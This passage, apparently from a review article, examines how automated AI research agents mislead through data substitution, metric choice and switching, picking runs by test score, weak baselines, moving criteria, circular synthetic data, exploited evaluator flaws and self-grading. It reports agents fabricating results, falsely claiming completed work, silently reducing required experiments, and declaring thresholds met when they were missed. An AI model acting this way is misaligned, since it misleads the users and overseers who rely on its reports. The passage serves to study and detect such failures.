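Undisclosed data substitution can account for only part of these figures. But the agents differed widely despite having the same topics, guidelines and hardware, so automating research does not inevitably lead to misreporting on this scale. Claude Code's fabrications were occasional and followed failed experiments, as in MLR-Bench.

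The newest models appear in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), which asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, given a research direction from a scientist who had worked on the original. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, but violating a single criterion was enough to fail. Outright invention was rare, unlike in MLR-Bench. The automated judge found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only two submissions. False claims of completed work were much more common (68 submissions), although GPT-6 Astra made them in only one of its 15.

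Lee and colleagues also read the run histories of 64 submissions. In 21 of them, the agent had reduced the required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison. The researchers note that such changes can be reasonable in research. An agent can also shrink a test by accident. Claude Fable 5 planned to evaluate four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. As a result, the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

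Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined the same submissions by hand-labelling 256 numerical claims from 18 papers and looking for the source of each in the agent's files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, so "fabricated" is the wrong word for most of them. An automatic check for whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. The other unsupported numbers had no source that the annotators could find, which does not prove invention, because an agent may compute a value and not save it. The researchers also had a second automated judge grade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many as the original judge, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the choice of judge.

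Agents can also document their work well. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent supplied a single script to reproduce every result in the paper.

### Prototyping and evaluation

Using reduced data is often good practice. A researcher with a new spam filter may first run her code on 200 messages, because a bug that would waste a day on the full dataset shows up within a minute on so few. She may also use made-up messages to check that the program counts correctly. If she runs the finished filter on the full test set and reports that score, her paper doesn't need to mention the 200 messages.

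A trial run becomes an evaluation when its score goes into the results table, and it should then be judged by the data it used, whatever the researcher or system called it at the time. In run 11, Agent Laboratory used synthetic data, described in its logs as a means of faster training or prototyping. That would have been a good reason if a run on the real data had followed, but the paper reported the score on the synthetic data instead.

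Evaluating on reduced data can be legitimate too, if the paper says so clearly. Codex, the agent with the fewest mismatches in the study by Zhang and colleagues, often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. One title begins "DriftAnswer-Py: A 12-Item Executable Pilot", so readers can see immediately how little data there is. Zhang and colleagues still classed 41% of Codex's papers as underpowered, meaning the experiments were too limited. Those papers are weak evidence, though most of them are not misleading.

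Disclosure fixes some substitutions better than others. If the system tested on a random subset, disclosing that fixes nearly the whole problem, because readers can work out the margin of error and judge whether a claimed improvement is larger. For example, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points on 500 rows, compared with 0.8 points on 10,000. The paper also has to explain how the system picked the rows, since a subset of short or simple rows would be an easier test.

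Disclosing that the data is synthetic corrects the false statement but doesn't make the comparison with the SOTA score valid. That score comes from the original dataset, so a higher score on different data doesn't show that the new method is better. The system would also have to run the baseline on the synthetic data. Even then, the result would apply only to that data, which the system could have built to suit its own method.

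If a system made up results after a failed run, the only useful disclosure is that the experiment failed. For Agent Laboratory's run 16, by contrast, one sentence stating how many test rows the system used and how it chose them would have been enough.

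## Which metrics do they report, and do they change them between runs?

A system that tests its method on exactly the data the user supplied can still mislead readers through its choice of metric, because the same answers can score high on one metric and low on another.

### How a metric misleads

In the spam example, only 50 of the 1,000 test messages are spam, so the useless filter that lets everything through has an accuracy of 95%. Its recall, the share of spam that it catches, is zero. Balanced accuracy averages the share of spam and the share of ordinary mail that a filter gets right. For the useless filter this is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. The better filter, which catches 40 of the 50 spam messages and wrongly flags 20 ordinary ones, has a balanced accuracy of about 89%. The two filters differ by 2 points in accuracy and 39 points in balanced accuracy.

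The same thing happens with real results. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer, a program that predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper. They compared it with human reviewers and with the simple rule of rejecting everything:

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Automated reviewer | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
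| Human reviewers | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The automated reviewer has a clearly higher F1 score than the human reviewers, but its accuracy is lower than theirs and no better than that of rejecting every paper. The rankings differ because it accepts papers much more readily than the humans do. It accepted 45% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the humans, and rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for the humans.

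The human figures come from a different conference, so the comparison is rough. In their text, Lu and colleagues rely on F1 and balanced accuracy, which are sensible metrics when about two thirds of the papers were rejected. They also report accuracy in the same table, so readers can see how the ranking would change if accuracy were used instead.

### Two metrics designed to disagree

It is hard to prove that researchers chose a metric to flatter their results, since there is often a good reason for the choice. For example, when a method predicts a number such as a price, they can average the errors or average their squares. Squaring gives large errors more weight, which suits only some purposes. Luo and colleagues wanted two equally justifiable metrics, so they invented a pair for SPR, their task of classifying rows of coloured shapes.

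Both metrics are versions of accuracy in which some rows count for more than others. Let *sᵢ* be the number of different shapes in row *i* and *cᵢ* the number of different colours, each from 1 to 4. Let *rᵢ* be 1 if the method classifies the row correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) and colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) are then

SWA = Σ *sᵢrᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

CWA = Σ *cᵢrᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

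Suppose a test set has only four rows:

| Row | Different shapes | Different colours | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The method gets two of the four rows right, so its accuracy is 50%. Its SWA is (1 + 2) / (4 + 4 + 1 + 2) = 3/11, or 27%. Its CWA is (4 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 4 + 4) = 8/11, or 73%. An author who wanted the method to look good would report the CWA and omit the SWA.

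For the experiment, the researchers drove the two metrics apart with wrong labels. They left the training labels correct and added errors only to the test set. In one version, they flipped labels in rows with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In the other, they flipped labels in rows with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. To check that this worked, they ran a simple method based on symbol counts:

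| Test set | Accuracy | SWA | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 95.14% | 95.19% | 95.15% |
| Errors in rows with four shapes | 71.51% | 68.03% | 71.45% |
| Errors in rows with four colours | 66.48% | 66.62% | 61.63% |

The gaps of 3.4 and 5.0 points are much smaller than those in the four-row example, but with 10,000 test rows they are too large to be due to chance. They would also be large enough to tempt a dishonest author, since machine learning papers often claim improvements of a point or two.

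The published description of the errors doesn't quite fit these numbers. Luo and colleagues wrote that they flipped 30% of the high-complexity rows. That could lower CWA by at most 30 points, because the flipped rows would carry at most 30% of the total weight, but CWA fell by 33.5 points. The figures make more sense if the flipped rows made up 30% of the whole test set. The experiment depends only on the direction of each gap, which is the same either way.

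### What the systems reported

The prompt instructed the systems to "use evaluation metrics like" CWA and SWA, to report the final performance on "the provided metrics" and to compare it with the SOTA score. Luo and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt, one with SWA first and one with CWA first. They combined each version with each kind of error and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 40 runs per system:

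| Listed first | Higher score by design | Agent Laboratory reported | The AI Scientist v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | CWA | SWA only: 10 | SWA only: 2, both: 5, neither: 3 |
| SWA | SWA | SWA only: 10 | Both: 4, neither: 6 |
| CWA | CWA | Both: 10 | Both: 6, neither: 4 |
| CWA | SWA | SWA only: 3, both: 7 | Both: 7, neither: 3 |

Agent Laboratory's choice of which metrics to report depended mainly on which one was named first. When SWA was first, it reported SWA alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which SWA was the less favorable score. When CWA was first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million experiments.

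The system usually took the first four datasets listed, but it did not choose metrics by list order alone, since it never reported CWA alone, even when CWA came first. Something else in the prompt or the model must bias the choice towards SWA. Luo and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry.

In 16 of its 40 runs (30% to 60% of the runs in each combination), The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric named in the prompt. It used the F1 score, the training loss or measures of its own instead. The word "like" in the prompt may have encouraged this by making the two metrics sound like examples, but the prompt later refers to "the provided metrics", which makes substitutes much harder to justify.

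Training loss is a worse substitute than F1. F1 at least measures how well the method classifies the rows, whereas a method can get an almost perfect training loss by memorising every row it was trained on. The prompt also required a comparison with the SOTA score, and any substitute makes that comparison invalid, because an F1 score of 72% doesn't show that a method beats an SWA of 70%.

### Did the systems choose the flattering score?

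The systems never reported CWA alone in the 40 runs where the errors lowered SWA and doing so would have made the results look better. They reported SWA alone in 25 runs. It was the higher score in 13 of these and the lower score in 12, as one would expect if the choice had nothing to do with the results.

The timing is also evidence against Agent Laboratory having chosen its metric to flatter its results. It fixed the metric in the plan, before it had any test scores, and the correct training labels did not show which metric would be lower. In three runs it dropped CWA after seeing it listed first, and CWA was the lower score each time, which fits that explanation. But a difference of three in ten against none in ten could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21).

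In the journal version, Luo and colleagues conclude that the behaviour indicates "instability rather than deliberate selective reporting". This fits The AI Scientist v2 well, since it reported different metrics when given the same prompt. Agent Laboratory was more stable. It made the same choice in all ten runs in three of the four combinations, but that choice changed with a detail of the wording that should not matter.

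The evidence about the substitute metrics is weaker, because Luo and colleagues counted how often The AI Scientist v2 replaced the requested metrics, but their preprint does not list the scores it reported instead. In the check with the simple method, plain accuracy was almost equal to the higher of the two requested metrics under both kinds of error. Switching to accuracy, or to a similar measure such as F1, would therefore have hidden the low score while still giving a result close to the high one. The substitutions were about as common when SWA was the lower score (7 of 20 runs) as when CWA was (9 of 20), so there is no sign that the system chose them strategically, but they may still have made some papers look better than they should.

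Ten runs per combination are enough to establish a large effect, such as that of the order on Agent Laboratory, but not to measure a rate precisely. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. For The AI Scientist v2, three out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with 26% to 88%, so the difference between 30% and 60% could easily be due to chance. Pooling all 40 runs gives a better estimate of how often it ignored both metrics, which is 40% with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 57%.

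The experiment also doesn't rule out that a system would choose a flattering metric in other circumstances. The gap between SWA and CWA was modest, and a system that commits to a metric in advance can't pick the better score later. In SciIntegrity-Bench's direct test of metric cherry-picking, newer models had no failures in 21 runs.

The motive makes little difference to someone reading the paper. If it reports only an SWA of 68%, the reader can't know that the user also asked for CWA, or that CWA was 71%.

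### When the metric misses the aim

A metric can also be wrong because it doesn't measure what the study set out to improve. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an example from the first version of The AI Scientist, run with GPT-4o. The researchers asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

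This version needs a code template from the user. The researchers' template trained a simple recommendation method on MovieLens-100k, a dataset of film ratings. It scored the method by root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures how far predicted ratings are from the real ones, so lower is better. The system proposed ten ideas, and the researchers added two. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven each led to a paper.

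In one of these papers, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a better RMSE and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use increased. RMSE does not measure energy use. The time saving is less than 1%, and the system did not check whether training time normally varies by that much. The increase in memory use may even mean that the algorithm needs more energy than before. A proper test would have measured energy use directly and checked that accuracy didn't fall too much.

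Another experiment was about cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a method works. The usual form, k-fold cross-validation, splits the data into *k* parts and trains the method *k* times, leaving out a different part each time. A newer variant, e-fold cross-validation, uses fewer rounds to save energy. It should be judged on how much energy it saves and how close its estimate comes to that of the full procedure. The system planned to try two, three, four and five rounds, but its code always used two. The system also didn't rerun k-fold cross-validation for comparison, yet it reported that the e-fold variant performed better. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible, because e-fold cross-validation can save energy but by design cannot perform better.

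The system's reviewing program recommended rejecting all seven papers, partly because they used a single small dataset. The researchers had chosen that dataset, and the program missed the serious flaws. The researchers' template may also have contributed to the confusion about energy, since it scored every experiment by RMSE and so made a lower RMSE look like success. The system could finish a paper without checking its metric against its aim, but we can't tell how common such mismatches are from seven papers produced with one template and a 2024 model.

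### When the metric changes inside one project

The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiment versions, with new versions branching from earlier ones. According to Yamada and colleagues, a language model writes a new plan and new code for each version. The system runs the code and stores the performance metrics it produces. Because the code includes the evaluation, two branches can compute different metrics.

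AIDE, an earlier machine learning engineering system that inspired The AI Scientist v2, gives each candidate a single score, such as validation accuracy, and uses it to guide the search. The AI Scientist v2 instead has a language model compare candidates using its overall judgement. This is more flexible, because a single number can't capture everything that makes an experiment worth pursuing, but it also means that candidates no longer have to share a metric.

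Yamada and colleagues describe a design that allows branches to use different metrics, but they do not report that any did. The warning about validation loss that codepointer found in the code suggests that the developers expected such cases.

Suppose one branch produces the better of the two spam filters from the earlier example, and its code computes an accuracy of 97%. A second branch produces a filter that catches 45 of the 50 spam messages and wrongly flags 10 ordinary ones, but its code computes F1, which is 86%. The second filter is better on both metrics, with 98.5% accuracy against 97% and an F1 of 86% against 73%. A language model that compares 97% with 86% may still choose the first filter, and rerunning that filter with other random seeds would not reveal the mistake.

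Scores can also stop being comparable when a metric's formula stays the same but the test data change. Lu and colleagues show part of a real search in which The AI Scientist studied how to stop image models from relying on misleading shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit. In one version, the system balanced the combinations of colour and digit in both the training and test sets because some groups had been empty. This was a sensible repair, but it changed what test accuracy measured, so a higher score afterwards might not mean the method had improved.

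Changing a metric halfway through a project is often right. A researcher who realises that accuracy is useless when spam is rare should switch to F1, recompute it for the earlier versions of her spam filter, and mention the change in her paper. The AI Scientist v2 has instructions to save metrics and losses from every run, but to compute a new metric for an old run, it would also need the individual predictions.

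A metric can even change by accident during the write-up, as some of the misattributed numbers in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues show.

### How often luck produces a win

The more scores a system computes, the more likely it is that one of them will look good by luck. Suppose it tests a useless method on four datasets with five metrics each and compares every score with the baseline. That makes 20 comparisons. Suppose also that each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement where there is none, which is the usual standard. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false improvement is

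1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Real metrics are not independent. Accuracy and F1 use the same predictions, so if one is high by luck, the other probably is too. If the five metrics on each dataset always agreed, the 20 comparisons would amount to only four, and the chance of a false improvement would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The true figure would lie between 19% and 64%, still far above the 5% that a reader would assume from a single reported result.

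SWA and CWA normally agree closely. On correct labels, the simple method's two scores differed by only 0.04 points. Choosing the better score would therefore gain an author almost nothing in ordinary use, so the researchers had to add errors to the labels to create an incentive to do it.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.25% level, and the overall chance of a false improvement falls to just under 5%. This works only if the author counts every comparison, including those left out of the paper. Choosing among finished runs by their test scores adds more comparisons.

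Many automated papers don't include a significance test. The papers that Beel and colleagues examined had no confidence intervals or p-values. If any higher score counts as an improvement, a method that is only as good as the baseline will seem better in about half of comparisons. In 20 independent comparisons, the chance that it never seems better is about one in a million.

### Outcome switching in medical trials

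Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Before a clinical trial starts, they are supposed to register its outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment, such as five-year survival. If they switch outcomes after seeing the data, they can pick one that improved by chance.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked how often published trials depart from their registered outcomes. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. For each trial, it compared the published outcomes with those in the protocol written before the trial began or, if there was no such protocol, with those in a public register. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

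Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies that broke the guidelines in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes, which are the most important ones, and 55% of their secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. Two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter.

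The researchers counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change, because there are often valid reasons for one. They followed the same rule in their own paper, stating that they had added two outcomes at the end of the study that were not in their original plan.

Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge authors' motives, so their figures don't show how many changes made the results look better. In a 2015 review they cite, eight studies examined whether outcome switching affected statistical significance, and in half of the trials the switching favoured significant results. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see the outcomes that trial authors had left out.

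A similar count works for the AI scientist systems if the user's prompt is treated as the trial protocol. Luo and colleagues ran each system 40 times and asked for two metrics each time, or 80 per system. Agent Laboratory reported 57 (71%) and The AI Scientist v2 reported 46 (58%). These rates are close to the human authors' rates, but the systems had a much easier task because they had only two metrics to report per run, both named in the prompt, while the average trial had more than 13 planned outcomes.

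## How can an experiment be set up so that it cannot fail?

An experiment supports a claim only if it would probably have turned out differently had the claim been false. Let *t* be the chance that the experiment meets its success criterion if the claim is true, and *f* the chance if the claim is false. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by *t*/*f*. With *t* = 80% and *f* = 5%, which are common targets in experimental research, a success makes the odds 16 times as high. With *t* = 100% and *f* = 95%, a success raises the odds by only about 5%. If the experiment cannot fail, *t* and *f* are both 100%, so a success does not change the odds.

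An experiment can be set up so that it almost cannot fail, even if every number in the paper is true. The researchers may pick the luckiest of many runs, compare the method with a poor baseline, or choose the success criterion after seeing the results. They may also use data that already contain the effect, or grade the work themselves.

### Reporting the run with the best test score

The test set should be used only for the final score, not to choose the method. Luo and colleagues examined whether test scores influence the language models that choose among candidate experiments in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

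The researchers gave each system an SPR dataset with 10,000 test examples and no wrong labels, and had it carry out complete research projects. From each project's log, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, along with each candidate's plan, code and results. These formed the control condition. For the manipulated condition, they reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. In a hypothetical example, the candidate with the best validation score has 90% in validation and 89% on the test set, and the one with the worst has 70% and 69%. After the reversal, the first has 90% and 69%, and the second has 70% and 89%.

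A judge that relied on training and validation scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions. The researchers used 20 projects per system and ran the judge ten times on each, for 200 trials per condition:

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, control | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
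| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both judges, but they influenced The AI Scientist v2's more. The average rank of Agent Laboratory's choice went from 1.4 to 2.3, where an even draw would give 3, so its judge still gave more weight to training and validation scores than to test scores. For The AI Scientist v2, the average went from 1.3 to 3.5, so its judge gave test scores more weight than training and validation scores combined. It chose either the best-trained or the worst-trained candidate in 80.5% of trials, so it seems to have followed one set of scores and disregarded the other most of the time.

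Only The AI Scientist v2 showed the "strong preference for candidates with high test performance" that Luo and colleagues attribute to both systems in the journal version. Agent Laboratory chose one of the two candidates with the highest test scores in only 25% of the manipulated trials, less than the 40% expected from choosing uniformly at random.

The evidence for Agent Laboratory is also weaker than its p-value (below 10⁻¹⁰) suggests, because the 200 trials come from only 20 projects. If the judge always gave the same answer for the same project, the trials would contain no more information than 20 independent ones. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the difference between the two conditions, would then fall to a tenth of its value, from 62 to 6.2 (p = 0.18) for Agent Laboratory and from 180 to 18 (p = 0.001) for The AI Scientist v2. Only the result for The AI Scientist v2 would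 still be statistically significant. This is the worst case, and a project-by-project comparison would be more sensitive.

The judge's design causes this. Its instructions favour candidates with strong results, and the developers give it the test scores along with everything else, so a higher test score directly raises a candidate's chances.

Like the judge, a careful researcher would hesitate to choose a method that scored 90% in validation and 69% on the test set, because it looks broken. But she would look for the fault, which might be a bug or a difference between the two datasets, rather than switch to a method that did well only on the test set and badly in training and validation, since that gap is just as suspicious.

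The experiment tested only the judge. The researchers gave it altered scores and recorded its choice, but no system wrote a paper based on that choice. In Agent Laboratory, the chosen program is also only the starting point for further improvements. The results therefore don't show how inflated the scores in finished papers are. Luo and colleagues call the behaviour "functionally equivalent to automated p-hacking". This describes the mechanism fairly, but the damage depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test set.

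### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

In ordinary use, validation and test scores mostly agree, so a clearly better method wins whichever score the judge uses. Judging by test scores does harm when the candidates are about equally good and their ranking depends on luck.

Suppose a system tries *n* methods that all have a true accuracy of *p*, tests each on *N* items, and reports the highest score. Each score varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). The highest of *n* such scores lies above *p* by an average of

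*mₙ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*),

where *mₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With a true accuracy of 70%, the average exaggeration in percentage points is:

| Methods tried | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

If 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best of them would score 72.7% on average on a test set of 1,000 items, which could look like a real advance over a 70% baseline. Making the test set ten times larger cuts this exaggeration by about two thirds, while increasing the number of methods from 20 to 100 raises it by only a third.

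The formula assumes the scores are independent. Methods tested on the same items usually fail on many of the same ones, which brings their scores closer together. At a correlation of 0.5, the 2.7 points shrink to 1.9.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a test of newer models on 240 simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so every significant result was false. In each experiment, a language model tried different ways of adjusting the analysis over ten rounds, saw the estimate and p-value each time, and then reported whether the effect was significant. Across eleven models, false positives occurred in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments instead of the expected 5%. Ten independent analyses would have produced at least one false positive in 40% of experiments, but these analyses used the same data, and the model reported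 its last analysis even if an earlier one had been more significant.

The false-positive rate was 5.4% to 7.9% when the models had to commit to each analysis before seeing the next batch of data. The researchers then reran these analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one, and the rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The false positives therefore came from choosing among the analyses after seeing the results, not from the analyses themselves.

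### Comparing with a weak baseline

A method can also win by a wide margin, without luck, if the baseline is weak enough. Human researchers often make the mistake of using weak baselines. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Standard numerical methods can already solve these equations, so the usual claimed advantage of machine learning is speed.

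A standard solver can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim therefore set two rules for a fair comparison: the two methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for the problem. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1% or 1 second to reach an error of 2%, while a neural network takes 2 seconds to reach an error of 2%. The network is 50 times faster than the solver's slow setting, but it takes twice as long as the solver at equal accuracy.

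The review found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, and 60 of them (79%) broke at least one of the rules. Only 14 clearly or probably used a strong baseline, and these tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so the true share of weak baselines may be higher. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine learning method in seven. These came mostly from highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

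Another problem is that AI scientist systems often build the baseline themselves. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at the AI company Lossfunk to produce a machine learning paper with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, and Claude models wrote the code. One project needed a comparison with Dreamer, a well-known method that learns to act by building a model of its surroundings. The coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software library and mistakenly trained it with rewards that were always zero. This version performed 95% below published benchmarks.

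Almost any new method would beat such a baseline. In this case, the pipeline's evaluating agent called the comparison invalid, so no false claim resulted. But the agent compared the baseline with published results only after the experiment had run.

The test can also be too easy for either method to fail. Another of the four projects proposed a planning method meant to avoid disasters better than an existing one. The agents tested both on FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Both methods had a disaster rate of practically zero, so the experiment could not show which was better. Both would still have passed if the success criterion had been "avoids disasters". The evaluating agent caught this problem too, but the agents that designed the test had not.

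Some systems have a single baseline built in. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) starts from an existing paper and edits that paper's code until it beats the original method. A reviewer objected that the system made no comparison with other methods. Its developers agreed, but replied that autonomous systems could not yet choose suitable competitors and reproduce them accurately. If so, users who want a strong baseline have to provide it themselves.

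Developers of automated research tools can make this mistake too. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods did about as well as elaborate ones in several domains, and that researchers in this area often don't compare against them. An apparent gain may come from something other than the search procedure, such as expert knowledge the developers supplied.

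### Setting the criterion after the result

A success criterion limits *f* only if the researcher fixes it in advance. If she can move the threshold afterwards, she can set it just below whatever score she got.

Agents have helped people do something similar in commercial experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the outcomes. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that in "a number of sessions" an AI agent recommended tricks such as removing the data from unfavourable days. Some users had asked for this kind of help. A typical request was to find any seven-day period in which the new version was significantly better.

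A hypothetical 28-day test of a useless change contains four separate weeks, so checking each week gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, as with any four independent comparisons. If a week can start on any day, there are 22 overlapping periods to check, so the true chance is higher. The paper gives no rate for such sessions, and users are partly responsible for them. But agents make the practice easier, because each further comparison takes almost no effort.

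A rule to keep going until the method beats the baseline has the same effect, even though the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a baseline has scored 70% on 1,000 test items. A system makes edits that don't improve the method, and each new score varies independently by chance around 70%. A single edit has about a 24% chance of beating the baseline by at least one point. Within ten edits, the chance is about 94%. *Jr. AI Scientist* has a rule to edit the code until it surpasses the baseline, which carries this risk if the system checks for success on the same data it uses for the final score.

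The hypothesis can also change, as it did in the only one of Lossfunk's four projects that led to a finished paper. The project tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety rules, by giving the model the same prompt several times and measuring how much its answers differed in meaning. The original hypothesis was that this would work clearly better than a simpler measure of consistency. When this hypothesis failed, an agent replaced the project's five hypotheses with seven new ones, the first of which was that the method would do worse than simple baselines on the same benchmark.

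That prediction had little chance of failing, because the system already knew the method had done badly there. A paper that presented it as the original hypothesis would have made a failure look like a success. But the abstract of the published paper states the original idea and reports that the method missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks. Most of the other new hypotheses were really tested, for example on a second benchmark and with reworded prompts. Changing a hypothesis after a result is normal in research, as long as readers can tell which predictions came first.

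### Data that already contain the effect

When an AI scientist system generates its own data, it can build the conclusion into them. Suppose a system tests the idea that spam contains more exclamation marks than ordinary mail by writing a filter that counts them. It has no real emails, so it writes a program that generates messages, with five exclamation marks in every spam message and none in the others. The filter scores 100%, but the experiment is circular because the filter only detects what the generator put in. The score doesn't show how well the filter would work on real spam.

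The closest documented cases are the runs in which The AI Scientist v2 scored 100%, or close to it, on data other than the noisy SPR data it had received. These scores are consistent with the system having built a dataset around its method, but they don't prove it, since an easy dataset with correct labels would give the same scores.

A test on synthetic data is not always circular. SPR is synthetic too, but the systems under test did not choose the hidden rule, and their methods could fail to learn it. In many fields, researchers need synthetic data to check an analysis, because they know the right answer only when the data are synthetic.

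*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that uses synthetic data in this way. It writes programs to estimate the effect of a cause, such as a new policy, from data that don't come from a randomised experiment. Before using such a program, the system generates data with a known effect, data with no effect, and data that violate the assumptions of the analysis. The program has to recover the effect where there is one, and its built-in checks have to detect the violations.

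A useless program that always reports an effect would pass every test on data that contain one, so it can fail only if the tests include data without an effect. Even this safeguard is incomplete if language models write both the data generator and the analysis, because they may misunderstand the problem in the same way in both.

### When a faulty evaluator decides what counts as success

A system that searches for high scores can also find errors in the program that computes them. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's basic calculations on a graphics chip. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on Hackster.io, reports that outsiders could not reproduce the speedups the company had measured. Sakana AI then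 admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results, so they could be fast without giving the right answer.

Seven months later, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers measured how much such flaws can inflate results. They ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for kernels written by language models. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known flaws, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

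In some of these tasks, part of the calculation had no effect on the result, so a kernel could leave it out. Others compared the new kernel with inefficient baseline code. Even the figure of 1.49 may overstate the speedup in practical use, because KernelBench tests every kernel on inputs of a single size and form. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs, on which their system still reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on individual operations, so the ability was real, though the original results exaggerated it.

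In this case, people had written the faulty evaluator. The AI Scientist v2 writes its own evaluation code, so an error there can persist through the whole project unless the judge or a person notices it. Lange and colleagues could at least compare results across a fixed set of tasks, which is impossible if every project has a new evaluator.

### When agents grade their own work

Agents may also declare success without exploiting any flaw. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents did so repeatedly despite clear failures. They traced this to the evaluating agent's reliance on summary reports that the coding agent had written during the experiment, instead of the raw logs. Any optimism in the summaries carried over into the evaluation. In the jailbreak project, it took a person to notice that some outputs were degenerate, meaning they contained no usable information.

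This shows that the check was unreliable, even though the evaluating agent did catch a bad experiment in two cases. Trehan and Chopra can't say how unreliable it was, because they had only four projects and made no systematic count. They suspect that the optimism comes from training models to please their users, but they did not test this.

*CausalGame* (2026) has agents run experiments in a simulated world and then submit a design, which is scored independently against a fixed threshold, such as a survival rate of 75%. In 39 sessions, the agent claimed to have reached the threshold when its design had clearly missed it. Some agents made this claim before the result was available. One described its design as "comfortably above" the 75% threshold, but it scored 49.5%. Another was confident in a design that scored 31.9%.

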